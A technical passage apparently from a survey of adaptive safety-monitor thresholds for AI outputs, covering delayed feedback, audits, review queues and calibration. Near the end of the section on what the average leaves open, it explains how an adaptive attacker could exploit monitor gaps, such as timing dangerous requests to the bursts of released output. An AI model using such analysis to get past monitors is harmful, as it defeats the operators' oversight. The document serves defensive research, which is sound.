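With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, a harmful release lowers the threshold by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and any other result raises it by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.60 and an attacker produces only harmful outputs that score 0.5. The system releases the first two, and the threshold falls to 0.52 and then to 0.44. It blocks the next four while the threshold climbs back to 0.52, releases another, and repeats this cycle. From then on, one output in five gets through, which matches the target.

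The target therefore works as a quota. Every output in this stream is harmful and the operator would rather block them all, but the threshold rises after each block until another output gets through. The operator can release fewer only by setting a lower target.

The average comes out right because every loss leaves a trace in the threshold. Adding up T updates gives

total loss − αT = (first threshold − last threshold)/η.

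When the threshold reaches 0, the system blocks everything, so the loss is 0 and the threshold starts to rise. The right-hand side is therefore bounded, and after division by T the excess over the target shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022) proved this for general bounded losses in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*. They extended adaptive conformal inference, a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès that controls how often a prediction set, a list of plausible answers, misses the true one. They tested their method on road images in a replay experiment, which runs a method through stored data in order and reveals each label only when the method would have received it. The method had to predict a range of distances for every pixel. The target was for the range to contain the true distance for 80% of pixels, and the average over 2,000 images was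 80.00%, with every label available immediately.

Their theorem requires the strictest setting to give a loss below the target every time, and the most permissive setting to give a loss above it every time. Safety monitoring does not meet the second condition, because releasing everything causes no loss when the output is harmless. During a long run of harmless outputs, the threshold would rise past 1. The system already releases everything at that point, so further increases only delay its response to later harm. With a target of 1 in 10,000, a run of 99 million harmless outputs would raise the threshold by 9,900 steps of size η, and it would take about 9,900 harmful releases to bring it back. An operator can prevent this by capping the threshold at 1. The cap can only make the system stricter, so the upper limit on the average loss still holds, though the average may settle below the target.

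### The same updates with late losses

If each loss arrives three outputs late, the operator applies the same update when the loss arrives. The table shows how the attack proceeds under both conditions.

| Output | Threshold, prompt losses | Action | Threshold, late losses | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Release | 0.60 | Release |
| 2 | 0.52 | Release | 0.60 | Release |
| 3 | 0.44 | Block | 0.60 | Release |
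| 4 | 0.46 | Block | 0.60 | Release |
| 5 | 0.48 | Block | 0.52 | Release |
| 6 | 0.50 | Block | 0.44 | Block |
| 7 | 0.52 | Release | 0.36 | Block |
| 8 | 0.44 | Block | 0.28 | Block |
| 9 | 0.46 | Block | 0.20 | Block |

When losses arrive late, the system releases five harmful outputs before it blocks any. A threshold of 0.44 would then be low enough, but three more losses have yet to arrive, and they lower the threshold to 0.20. At that threshold, the system would also block harmless outputs with scores between 0.20 and 0.5.

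The threshold then does not rise back above 0.5 until output 25. From there, the system repeatedly releases four harmful outputs in a row and blocks the next sixteen. The long-run average is still one in five, but the harm now comes in bursts. A smaller step would reduce the overshoot but slow the response when an attack begins.

### What the delayed guarantee promises

Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give a bound for this delayed rule. The average loss over T outputs differs from the target by at most

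B/(ηT) + (d_max + 1)/T,

where B is the largest possible risk score, η is the step size and d_max is the longest delay, counted in outputs. The bound covers any sequence of outputs and any delays up to d_max, provided that every loss eventually arrives. With the cap at 1, it limits only how far the average can exceed the target.

In the running example, a 14-day delay is 14 million outputs. Suppose the target is 1 harmful release in 10,000 outputs, and the operator wants the average to be within a tenth of that, or 1 in 100,000. The delay term alone then requires

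T ≥ 14,000,000 / 0.00001 = 1.4 × 10¹² outputs,

which would take the service about 3,800 years. The step size hardly matters. With B = 1 and η = 0.001, the first term adds only 1,000 to the 14 million in the numerator.

The number is so large because the guarantee assumes nothing about how common harm is. In the worst case, all 14 million outputs released before the first loss arrives are harmful, and the service needs 1.4 trillion outputs to bring the average harm rate down to 1 in 100,000. If the operator knew that no 14-day period could contain more than 1 harmful output in 1,000, the worst case would be 14,000 harmful outputs instead of 14 million, and the required time would fall to about four years. That is still a long time, and the assumption about the highest harm rate would have to be true.

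A worst-case bound does not predict a controller's usual behavior. Wang and Simeone replayed 2,151 medical images with simulated delays averaging 32 images and never exceeding 150. The bound's delay term alone allows a gap of 151/2,151, or about 0.07, from a target of 0.1, but the controller approached the target quickly when it received every late loss.

Typical performance depends on whether an old loss still describes current traffic. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) divides the delay by the time over which patterns in past errors fade. This ratio explained performance well in simulated forecasts where each error depended on the one before, but explained overall performance less well when the errors' variability or a hidden state persisted instead. By this reasoning, reports that take 14 days can help correct a six-month flaw, but reports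 of a two-day attack would arrive after it ended and tighten the threshold on traffic that no longer contains it.

### Weighting the losses that arrive

The guarantee for delayed losses fails if some losses never arrive. Inverse probability weighting can restore it when the operator knows the chance of seeing each loss. In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) leave the threshold unchanged when no feedback arrives and otherwise divide the usual update by the probability of feedback. If one loss in ten is seen, each one seen moves the threshold ten times as far as usual, so the average movement is the same as with full feedback.

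The researchers tested their method on locating a device inside one of three buildings from its wireless signal strength. The data contained every true position, but they revealed only 50%, 30% and 10% of them to the method in the three buildings. Over 2,400 cases, the share of prediction ranges that missed the true position converged to the 10% target. A competing method that doesn't guarantee this convergence ended above the target. The error bound depends on the smallest feedback probability, so one kind of case that almost never produces feedback can loosen the guarantee for the whole system.

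Random audits fit this scheme because the operator sets their probability. If each output receives prompt feedback with probability p, the delay term (d_max + 1)/T becomes 1/(pT). Auditing 1,000 of a million outputs a day gives p = 0.001. With η = 0.001, the expected average is guaranteed to be within 0.00001 of the target after 200 million outputs, or 200 days. In the worst case, prompt labels for one output in a thousand are therefore far more useful than complete labels that arrive two weeks late.

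Along the way, however, each harmful output that reviewers found would move the threshold by η/p = 1, from releasing everything to blocking everything. The threshold would then need about ten days of audits that found no harm to climb back. With η = 0.00001, each find would move it by only 0.01, but the guarantee would take about 27 years to reach the same precision. When harm is rare, the operator therefore has to choose between large jumps in the threshold and very slow adjustment.

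User reports fit the scheme less well, because the operator does not know the reporting rate. If the operator assumed a reporting rate five times the actual one, the true rate of harm would settle at five times the target.

### Following up only a few outputs

Some harms can be detected only by following up, for example by checking weeks later what happened after the system gave medical advice. Wang and Simeone therefore study an operator who can follow at most K released outputs at a time. Following only the most recent outputs works poorly when delays are long, because the operator drops each case for a newer one before learning its outcome.

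Their method chooses at random which outputs to follow and for how long. It draws a time limit for each new output and, if a place is free, follows the output until the loss arrives or the limit expires. It divides each observed loss by the probability that the time limit was long enough to observe it. Following more outputs lets the method observe more losses but fills the places more often, and this division does not correct for outputs the method turned away because no place was free.

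When the operator knows only the longest possible delay, the best design under their bound is simple: follow each output for the full period with a small probability p, and otherwise not at all. The gap from the target is then at most

B/(ηT) + 6.44 × (d_max/T)^(K/(K+1)).

The exponent is 1/2 with one place and approaches 1, the exponent for unlimited tracking, as places are added. A capacity of order ln(T/d_max) is enough to match the unlimited rate up to a constant factor. For the 1.4 × 10¹² outputs calculated earlier, that logarithm is about 12, even though 14 million outputs would be awaiting a label at any time.

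The constant matters in practice. With 12 places, bringing the second term down to 1 in 100,000 in the running example would take about 2.7 × 10¹³ outputs, twenty times as many as with unlimited tracking. With a single place, it would take 5.8 × 10¹⁸. An operator with small capacity also finds very few harmful outputs. With 1,000 places and a 14-day delay, the operator can follow at most 1 output in 14,000, or about 71 new ones a day. At the base rate of 1 in 10,000, one of these would turn out harmful about every 140 days.

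If delays are independent draws from a known distribution, the method can drop cases that are unlikely to produce a loss soon. The bound then depends on the average delay instead of the maximum.

The replay experiments covered tumour images, question answering, image classification and the choice of radio beams. All four datasets were fully labelled, and Wang and Simeone simulated the delays. Tracking the most recent cases reached the target only with at least eight places on the tumour images and at least sixteen on question answering. With few places, random tracking came closer to the target, and it improved as capacity grew. When it had few places, it handled missing feedback cautiously by marking larger areas as possible tumour.

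One shortcut, a design that assumed independent delays, produced nearly twice the target loss when short and long delays came in long runs. Another, a version set to follow more cases than it had room for, also missed the target. The targets in these experiments ranged from 2% to 30%, at least 200 times the target in the running example, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method works when almost every observed loss is zero.

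### Relaxing the threshold only on evidence

All the rules so far allow unsafe thresholds for a while, as long as the average recovers. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) give a stronger guarantee in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*. Their method starts at the strictest setting and relaxes it only when the labels show that a more permissive one is safe. With a probability of, say, 95%, every threshold it uses has a true average loss within the limit. "Anytime-valid" means that this holds however often the operator checks the results or changes the setting.

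For each candidate threshold, the method runs an imaginary bet that its risk is below the limit θ. The bettor starts with wealth of 1. If the system labels an output with probability q, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + b(θ − R/q) if it labels the output, and 1 + bθ if it does not.

Here b is the size of the bet, and R is the loss that the candidate threshold would have caused. If the true risk is at or above θ, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. When the wealth reaches 20, the method accepts the candidate as safe, provided it has already accepted all the stricter ones.

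The labelling probability may vary between outputs but must never fall below a fixed minimum. The method requests labels more often where the loss is hardest to predict, because labels are most valuable there. A model's prediction of the loss can make the estimates more precise. If the prediction is bad, the method relaxes the threshold more slowly but remains valid.

The minimum probability limits the size of the bets. With a harm limit of 1 in 10,000 and a uniform audit of 1 output in 1,000, the bet b can be at most about 0.001. If reviewers find no harm, the wealth grows by one part in ten million per output and reaches 20 after about 30 million outputs. That is a month of traffic and 30,000 labels, as many as the rule of three gives for a clean audit. At the largest bet, finding one harmful output among those the candidate would release reduces the wealth to zero. With a smaller bet,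 some wealth would remain, but reaching 20 would take longer.

Xu and colleagues suggest using their method to set a cut-off for harmful language model outputs, but they tested it on simulated data and on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They allowed labels for 30% of cases and set a risk limit of 10%. With the same number of labels, their selective policies reached less conservative settings than labelling every case or choosing cases at random. Unsafe settings appeared in fewer than 5% of trials, as the method guarantees.

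The guarantee depends on the assumption that cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If attackers change their methods, a threshold that was safe last month may be unsafe today, but the wealth accumulated from earlier cases would still count as evidence that it is safe.

### Labels only when the system declines to decide

In a cascade, only the cases that the first monitor forwards get labels. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this situation in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. In each round, the method either outputs a prediction set or requests the true label, never both, so it gets no feedback on its predictions.

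The method starts with a classifier and a finite list of thresholds between 0 and 1. At threshold m, the prediction set contains every label whose estimated probability is within m of the highest. The set normally contains one label at m = 0 and every label at m = 1. The aim is to include the true label in at least a fraction β of rounds while keeping the sets small.

A threshold earns a reward of 1 − m(1 − β) if its set contains the true label, and nothing if it does not. With β = 0.75, a correct set earns 0.90 at m = 0.4 and 0.75 at m = 1. A request for a label also earns nothing. In each round, the method then does one of two things:

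- With probability ε, it asks for the label and works out what every threshold would have earned. If a threshold would have earned R, the method adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε to that threshold's running total.
- Otherwise, it picks a threshold at random, favouring those with high totals, and gives the corresponding set. It then adds 1 to every total.

The average addition is ε[1 − (1 − R)/ε] + (1 − ε) = R. The totals are therefore correct on average for every threshold, even though the method never checks a set it has given out.

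This is a hard game in the classification of partial monitoring, so no method can achieve worst-case regret below order T^(2/3). Skalse and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/3) and prove that regret is at most T^(2/3)(2√ln n + 1), where n is the number of thresholds. Varying the chance of a query from round to round does not help in the worst case.

Low regret also ensures coverage, the share of rounds in which the method gives a set that contains the true label. The threshold m = 1 always earns β, so the best fixed threshold earns at least that much on average. A correct set never earns more than 1, so coverage is at least as high as the method's average reward. Expected coverage is therefore at least

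β − (2√ln n + 1)/T^(1/3).

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled as safe or as belonging to one of 13 risk categories. It includes ordinary prompts and adversarial ones, which are worded to evade a safeguard. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to classify ordinary prompts only. The last column of the table is calculated from the bound for 32 thresholds.

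| Prompts | Number | Classifier accuracy | Share queried | Shortfall from β that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,584 | 0.785 | 4.9% | 0.23 |
| Adversarial | 6,404 | 0.591 | 5.4% | 0.25 |

With β = 0.75, the bound thus guarantees expected coverage of only about 0.50 on the adversarial prompts. The classifier's top guess alone would do better, at about 0.56, even after losing 5.4% of rounds to queries. Actual coverage was well above the guarantee. With 8 thresholds, coverage was 0.776, compared with a guarantee of about 0.54, and the average set contained 5.75 of the 14 labels. With 64 thresholds, coverage was 0.721, compared with a guarantee of about 0.48, and the average set contained 2.99 labels.

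Skalse and colleagues also compared their method with adaptive conformal inference, which started with 2,141 labelled prompts for calibration and received the true label after every prediction. At similar coverage, adaptive conformal inference gave smaller sets, as expected. They describe the difference as surprisingly small, given that their method received only about 5% of labels. This is good evidence that sparse random queries can be enough to choose among a few dozen thresholds when the labels are correct and the target is moderate.

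The experiment is weaker evidence about preventing harm. Coverage counts every mistake equally, whether the set omits "safe" for a harmless prompt or the right risk category for a dangerous one. A set that contains both "safe" and a risk category can count as correct, but the operator still has to decide what to do with the prompt. The experiment also classified users' prompts, and a dangerous prompt does not always lead to a harmful output.

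The bound tightens slowly with more data. To reduce the allowed shortfall to 0.01 with 32 thresholds, the method needs about 105 million rounds and 223,000 queries. In the running example, that would take 105 days at about 2,100 queries a day, twice what the reviewers can handle. Reducing the shortfall to 0.00001 would take about 10¹⁷ rounds.

### What the average leaves open

The average loss over all outputs can be low even when the outputs that users receive carry a high risk. If a system blocks 90% of its outputs and 5% of the rest are harmful, its average loss is 0.5%. Kotte (2026) set targets for the released answers alone in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, and moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's own error rate was above the target. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of these cases, and so did adaptive thresholds at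 each of seven step sizes.

The result for adaptive thresholds should be read with some caution because Kotte's update, as printed, makes release harder when losses are low and easier when they are high, the opposite of a correction. If the experiments used that rule, they provide little evidence about adaptive thresholds in general. Kotte argues more persuasively that a system that observes losses only on released outputs cannot guarantee a limit on their risk at all times if the traffic can change arbitrarily. As in apple tasting, such a system can learn whether release has become safe only by releasing outputs. A monitor with access to every label, including those of withheld answers, correctly certified none of the 16 cases.

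A service can also meet a long-run target while releasing harmful outputs in **bursts**. If the target is an average of 100 harmful releases a day, the service could have none for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. If losses arrive 14 days late, a burst can run for two weeks before the threshold begins to move. Stricter blocking later brings the average back down but doesn't undo the harm. As in a staged rollout, a cap on released outputs still awaiting labels limits a burst directly.

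Harm can also fall mainly on one group. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of traffic and account for all 100 harmful releases a day. The service meets its overall target of 1 in 10,000, but people asking medical questions face a rate of 1 in 100. Feldman and colleagues show how to control several losses at once, and an operator can also give each group its own threshold. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies separate thresholds for different roles to language models' tool calls. As conditions changed, separate thresholds with online recalibration kept the worst violation rate between 0.1% and 0.5%. However, each group has fewer labels than the whole service, which is a serious limitation when the operator finds one harmful output every ten days across all groups.

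The long-run average also does not determine the right decision in a particular case. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, point out that long-run coverage does not fix the probability of a miss in any given round. Their method keeps average coverage on target but chooses each prediction set by the estimated loss from the action it would lead to. On four datasets, including one on flagging consumer complaints for review, it had a lower average loss than the methods they compared it with.

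An adaptive attacker can exploit all these gaps. As long as every loss arrives, the basic update limits the average loss even against such an attacker, but the attacker can still choose which harms to cause within that limit. In the late-loss example, harmful outputs get through four at a time at regular intervals, so anyone who noticed the pattern could save the most dangerous requests for those moments. A loss that counts severe harms more heavily would lower the threshold further after each one, but only after the harm had occurred.

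The query method of Skalse and colleagues gives less protection here. Its proof allows an adversary who knows the classifier and the algorithm, but requires all the prompts to be fixed before the first round. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who sees which requests succeed and rewrites the next ones accordingly. The adversarial prompts in WildGuardMix do not test this case, because they were written before the experiment and could not be adapted to the monitor's decisions.

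## Theory and simulation of review queues

Sending an output to review gets that case decided, produces a label, and takes up reviewers' time, so later cases wait longer. Most theory on delayed feedback takes the delay as given, as when user reports take 14 days whatever the operator does. But with a review queue, the controller causes part of the delay.

### How extra cases become delay

In the running example, reviewers can check 1,000 outputs a day. If the controller sends them 1,100 a day, the backlog grows by 100 daily. After 100 days, 10,000 outputs are waiting, and each new one waits ten days for its decision and its label.

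Waits also grow sharply as the workload nears full capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan its human review of posts. One simulation added a queue to a site with 1,660 hours of reviewer time. The site's workload rose by only 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, but the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343.

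Facebook relied on simulation because standard queueing formulas assume steady arrivals and enough reviewers, and it had neither. A post also does more harm the longer it waits, because more people see it.

### A model of content moderation

Lykouris and Weng (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. At most one post arrives in each period. The platform sees the post's type, such as text or video, but not its cost, which is positive for a harmful post and negative for a benign one. A post adds its cost in every period it stays online, up to a lifetime the platform knows.

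The platform makes three decisions:

- **Classification:** keep the new post online or remove it.
- **Admission:** add the post to the review queue or leave it out.
- **Scheduling:** choose which waiting post the reviewers take next.

The chance that reviewers finish a post in a given period depends on the post's type and on how many reviewers are working. They always discover the true cost and reverse the platform's decision if it was wrong. Until then the decision stands, so a harmful post that the platform kept continues to do harm.

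Without review, the platform can do no better than keep all posts of a type or remove them all. Let r be the average loss per post per period under the better of these two choices, compared with deciding every post correctly. If a text post is equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good per period, either choice loses 0.5, so r = 0.5. If 95% of videos do one unit of harm and the rest do one unit of good, removing them all loses only 0.05. Reviewing a text post therefore prevents ten times as much expected loss per period as reviewing a video.

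### Why two fixed thresholds waste reviewers

According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically set two thresholds on a post's expected cost. They remove posts above the upper one, keep posts below the lower one and review the rest.

But review doesn't always help when the expected cost is near zero. If every post of one type costs exactly 0.1, removing them all is always right and review changes nothing. If half the posts of another type cost 7 and half cost −5, the average is 1, but removing them all loses an average of 2.5 per period compared with removing only the harmful half. Sending posts to review when their expected cost is between −0.5 and 0.5 would therefore select the first type, where review is useless, and miss the second, where it would help.

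Fixed thresholds also do not adjust to the length of the queue. When many borderline posts arrive at once, some wait until their lifetimes are nearly over, and by then review can prevent little harm. When few arrive, reviewers sit idle while the platform makes avoidable mistakes on posts just outside the thresholds.

### Weighing mistakes against the queue

The alternative that Lykouris and Weng propose is called BACID. It admits a post of type k if

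β × rₖ × ℓₖ ≥ Qₖ,

where ℓₖ is the lifetime and Qₖ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The product rₖℓₖ is the expected loss if nobody reviews the post. The queue length stands for the delay that one more post would cause, and β sets the exchange rate between the two. With K types and a longest lifetime of ℓ, the recommended β is 1/√(Kℓ). For scheduling, BACID multiplies each type's queue length by its review speed and takes the oldest post of the type with the highest result.

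One of their simulations has two types of post, both with a lifetime of 500 periods, so the recommended β is about 0.032. Costs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. For the type with an average cost of 0.1, r is about 0.35 and the left side of the rule is 5.5, so BACID admits a post only while at most five are waiting. For the type with an average cost of −1, r is about 0.08, so BACID admits a post only while at most one is waiting.

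Regret here is the average extra loss per period compared with a plan that has the same review capacity but no waiting within short time windows. If the platform reviews nothing, or tries to review everything, regret can grow in proportion to ℓ. BACID keeps it to order √(Kℓ) for a fixed window length. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic rule of a standard kind can make regret grow more slowly than √ℓ in every case.

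The square root comes from choosing a queue limit that balances the loss from turning posts away against the loss from waiting. Suppose a post arrives in half of all periods, a busy reviewer finishes one in half of all periods, and r = 1. If the platform stops admitting posts when q are waiting, turning posts away adds an average loss of ℓ/(4q + 2) per period, and waiting adds at least q(q − 1)/(4q + 2). With a lifetime ℓ of 10,000 periods, the lower bound on the total loss per period is about 240 for a limit of 10, 50 for a limit of 100 and 250 for a limit of 1,000. The best limit is close to √ℓ, so the loss also grows as √ℓ.

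In the simulation, reviewers could handle less than two thirds of arriving posts on average, and their capacity fell by more than three quarters for 1,000 periods out of every 5,000. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for post lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. Rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that was given the arrival rates and the number of reviewers in every period. Their regret generally grew in proportion to the lifetime.

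### Reviewing some cases for their labels

BACID requires the distribution of costs within each type. When the platform must learn this distribution from reviews, a standard approach is to estimate r optimistically, using the highest value that is plausible given the labels so far. Uncertain types then look more worth reviewing. Lykouris and Weng note that a system deployed at Meta used a similar approach.

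They show that optimism can fail completely when types of content compete for reviewers. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, text posts had a lifetime of 10,000 periods and videos 1,000. Only text posts arrived in the first 5,000 periods. The admission rule let at least 35 text posts wait, but no more than eight videos, even with the highest possible estimate of r. Reviewers always took from the longer queue, so they never reached a video, although about 38,000 arrived. Without any labels for videos, the platform kept estimating their average cost at zero and left them all online, although 95% were harmful.

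The optimistic rule considers only what review would gain for the current post. But a video's label also helps the platform decide whether to keep or remove later videos. The improved algorithm, OLBACID, therefore has a second queue, which a post can enter if the labels so far leave it unclear whether its type is harmful on average. This queue holds one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. In the simulation, about 100 labels would be enough to tell whether videos are harmful on average.

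Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, OLBACID's regret over T periods is of order √(Kℓ) + Kℓ/√T, so the part due to learning shrinks as T grows. Reserving some reviewers permanently for labelling would also produce video labels, but Lykouris and Weng point out that it cannot adapt to changes in the flow of posts and can waste reviewers' time. Makhijani and colleagues simulated another safeguard, picking the next queue at random in fixed proportions, such as 60 to 40. This made better use of reviewers than a strict ranking of queues when capacity was high, but worse use when it was low.

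Platforms that describe posts by many features have too many types of post to track separately. A third version, COLBACID, groups types that take similar time to review and predicts costs from the features with a linear model. Its regret bound depends on the number of groups and features, not the number of types.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

Unlike removing a post, removing a chatbot's reply does little good once the user has read it, so the operator has to hold back a doubtful reply while the user waits. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a service of this kind, in which a chatbot handles each task first and a human agent takes over when necessary.

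Saketos and colleagues propose KL-PBD, an algorithm for the loop described in the first section, in which a controller releases a language model's answer or sends it to review. Each answer comes with one of K confidence levels. In the experiments, the model answers every question 20 times, the system uses the most common answer, and the confidence level is the number of the 20 answers that match it. The algorithm starts with no information about how accurate the answers at each level are.

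A wrong answer costs cₑ, a review has a fixed cost, and each waiting case adds a holding cost in every round. Let M(b) be the total cost of reviewing one more case when b are already waiting, including the delay it causes to later cases. If answers at some level are correct with probability h, releasing one has an expected cost of cₑ(1 − h). Review is therefore worthwhile when

h < 1 − M(b)/cₑ.

The right-hand side is the threshold. It falls as the queue grows, so the controller releases more doubtful answers when reviewers are busy.

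KL-PBD replaces the unknown h with a pessimistic estimate. If n reviewed answers at a level had an observed accuracy of ĥ, the estimate is the lowest accuracy q for which

n × [ĥ ln(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) ln((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T.

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly q fits the observed accuracy. A level with no labels gets an estimate of zero, so the algorithm initially treats all answers at that level as wrong.

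### One decision in numbers

In the main experiments, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round of waiting. Reviewers finish a case in 35% of rounds. Suppose they have checked 50 answers at some level and found 45 correct. The observed accuracy is 90%, but with T = 100,000 the pessimistic estimate is 56%.

M(b) is easiest to calculate in the last round, when no later cases can arrive. A new case then waits an average of (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds after the current one.

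| Cases already waiting | Cost of waiting | Total cost of review | Accuracy threshold | Decision at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 69% | Review |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 61% | Review |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 52% | Release |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 44% | Release |

In earlier rounds the thresholds are lower, because a new case may also delay later ones. If the observed accuracy stayed at 90%, the pessimistic estimate would pass 69% after about 115 labels. From then on, the algorithm would release every answer at this level, even with an empty queue. A controller given the true accuracy of 90% would have released them all from the start, so the earlier reviews are needed only because the algorithm has to estimate the accuracy.

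### How an early estimate can stop learning

KL-PBD's pessimistic estimate guards against the premature optimism described in the first section. Suppose the true accuracy at a level is 60%, low enough to justify review when the queue is empty. If a controller relied on the observed average, there would be a 60% chance that the first answer it saw was correct. Its estimate would then be 100%, and it would release every later answer at that level, so only cases already in the queue could provide labels to correct the mistake. KL-PBD would need 39 correct answers in a row before its estimate passed 69%, and the chance of that is about two in a billion.

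Saketos and colleagues ran the controller that relies on averages 100 times on one set of questions, and its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Runs with fewer reviews had higher regret on every dataset and model they tried, with correlations between review count and regret of −0.85 to −0.95.

KL-PBD's pessimism about accuracy makes uncertain cases look more worth reviewing, as did the optimism about review that failed for videos. Pessimism is enough for KL-PBD because its only choices are release and review. If answers at some level would not be worth reviewing even if they were all wrong, the controller should release them and needs no labels. Lykouris and Weng's platform can also remove posts, and it needs labels to determine whether removing them is better than keeping them. A safety controller that can block outputs has the same problem, so it needs some reviews purely for their labels.

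### Regret bounds and tests

If the accuracy at every level is at least γ away from any threshold it could be compared with, KL-PBD's regret is at most of order K log T/γ. Its worst-case regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Saketos and colleagues prove lower bounds that match these rates. Easy games in partial monitoring also have a √T rate, as expected when review is both a source of labels and one of the two options the learner compares.

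Regret is highest when accuracies are moderately close to the threshold. In a synthetic test with ten levels and 200,000 queries, it peaked at about 1,600 when accuracies were 2 percentage points from the threshold. It was about 235 at 15 points, because the levels were easy to tell apart, and 250 at a quarter of a point, because each mistake added little regret.

For more realistic tests, the researchers used questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical examinations). They drew 100,000 questions at random for each run and simulated the reviewers. The table shows average regret, measured in wrong answers, for Qwen3-4B, one of the three language models they used. KL-PBD+ is a less cautious version that subtracts a smaller safety margin from the observed accuracy.

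| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+ | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| KL-PBD+ ignoring the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |
| Observed averages, no pessimism | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Share of agreeing answers taken as the accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

Learning helped most on MedMCQA, where agreement between answers was a weak predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. Agreement predicted accuracy better on NuminaMath, and a controller that simply relied on it had lower regret than KL-PBD. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model.

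Ignoring the queue was usually the most damaging mistake. The exception in the table is GSM8K, where Qwen3-4B was right about 95% of the time and few answers needed review. In a separate test on MedMCQA with 50,000 queries, reviewers finished a case in 20% of rounds, and the queue was full 41% to 56% of the time under methods that ignored it. KL-PBD+ had a regret of 36, compared with 8,605 for the same method without queue awareness. When reviewers finished every case before the next query arrived, both versions had a regret of 42.

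A policy can have low regret and still make many errors, because regret compares it with an ideal policy that has the same slow reviewers. In another synthetic test, the language model alone was right 68% of the time. When reviewers finished a case in 20% of rounds, KL-PBD raised this to 77%. Its regret was equivalent to about 97 wrong answers over 50,000 queries, but users received about 11,450 wrong answers. When reviewers finished a case in every round, 99.4% of answers were right.

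### How well the models fit safety review

Neither model accounts for reviewers' mistakes, although people who look for rare events can miss a third or more of them. With KL-PBD, such misses would raise the estimated accuracy of a level, so the algorithm could stop reviewing that level while it was still dangerous.

A change in the traffic could have the same result. Saketos and colleagues assume that queries are independent and that the accuracy at each level never changes. Lykouris and Weng let arrivals and review capacity vary, but not the distribution of costs within a type. KL-PBD never reviews a level again once its estimate for that level is above the highest threshold, so it would not detect a new attack that made those outputs harmful. KL-PBD+ does return to such levels, but less and less often. Randomly auditing released outputs would continue to provide some labels, but would also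 lengthen the queue.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a system whose reliability drifts while its experts are congested. One of its policies lowers the threshold for expert review during drift, which reduces risk but lengthens the queue. Beyond a certain combination of arrivals and drift, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely. In the running example, a standard that required 1,200 reviews a day would exceed that limit, however well the controller chose the cases.

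The operator must also know how harmful each mistake is. If wrong answers were ten times as harmful as assumed in the worked decision, the highest threshold would rise from 69% to 97%, and many more answers would need review. The content moderation model also assumes that lifetimes are known and that a post does the same harm in every period it is online. On a real platform, a post can suddenly spread, so Makhijani and colleagues let the number of views change over time in their simulations.

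The evidence for KL-PBD comes from questions with checkable answers, which the language models often got wrong. Lykouris and Weng's simulations use invented costs, and half or more of the posts are harmful in the simulation that shows the failure on videos. Harm as rare as 1 in 10,000 outputs would require far more labels. Suppose an operator ran KL-PBD for 100 days in the running example, and review was worthwhile only at levels where more than 1 in 5,000 outputs was harmful. The algorithm would need about 107,000 labels from a level, with no harmful outputs among them, before it could stop reviewing that level altogether. At 1,000 reviews a day, collecting them would occupy all the reviewers for 107 days, longer than the run, for just one level.

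## Benchmark experiments on monitors and escalation

In most benchmark experiments on monitors, researchers split a fully labelled dataset, train a monitor on one part, set its threshold on a second part (the calibration set) and count its errors on the rest. The threshold then stays fixed, unlike the adjustable thresholds described earlier.

### Setting a threshold once

Suppose an operator wants at most 5% of harmless conversations to raise an alarm, and has 200 harmless conversations for calibration. Conformal risk control picks the most sensitive threshold for which

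(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 5%,

where m is the number of false alarms among the n harmless conversations. The added ones treat the next conversation as a false alarm, which is the worst case. With n = 200, the threshold can cause up to 9 false alarms. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold with a false alarm rate above 5%. A binomial test that limits the chance of this to 5% would allow only 4 false alarms.

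Learn-then-Test applies such a test to a list of candidate thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually starting with the most cautious. It accepts a candidate if the data make it implausible that the true risk exceeds the limit, and it stops at the first failure. All accepted thresholds simultaneously meet the limit with the chosen confidence. If the first candidate fails, the method returns no threshold.

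Both methods assume that later cases resemble the calibration set.

### A threshold on a verifier's score

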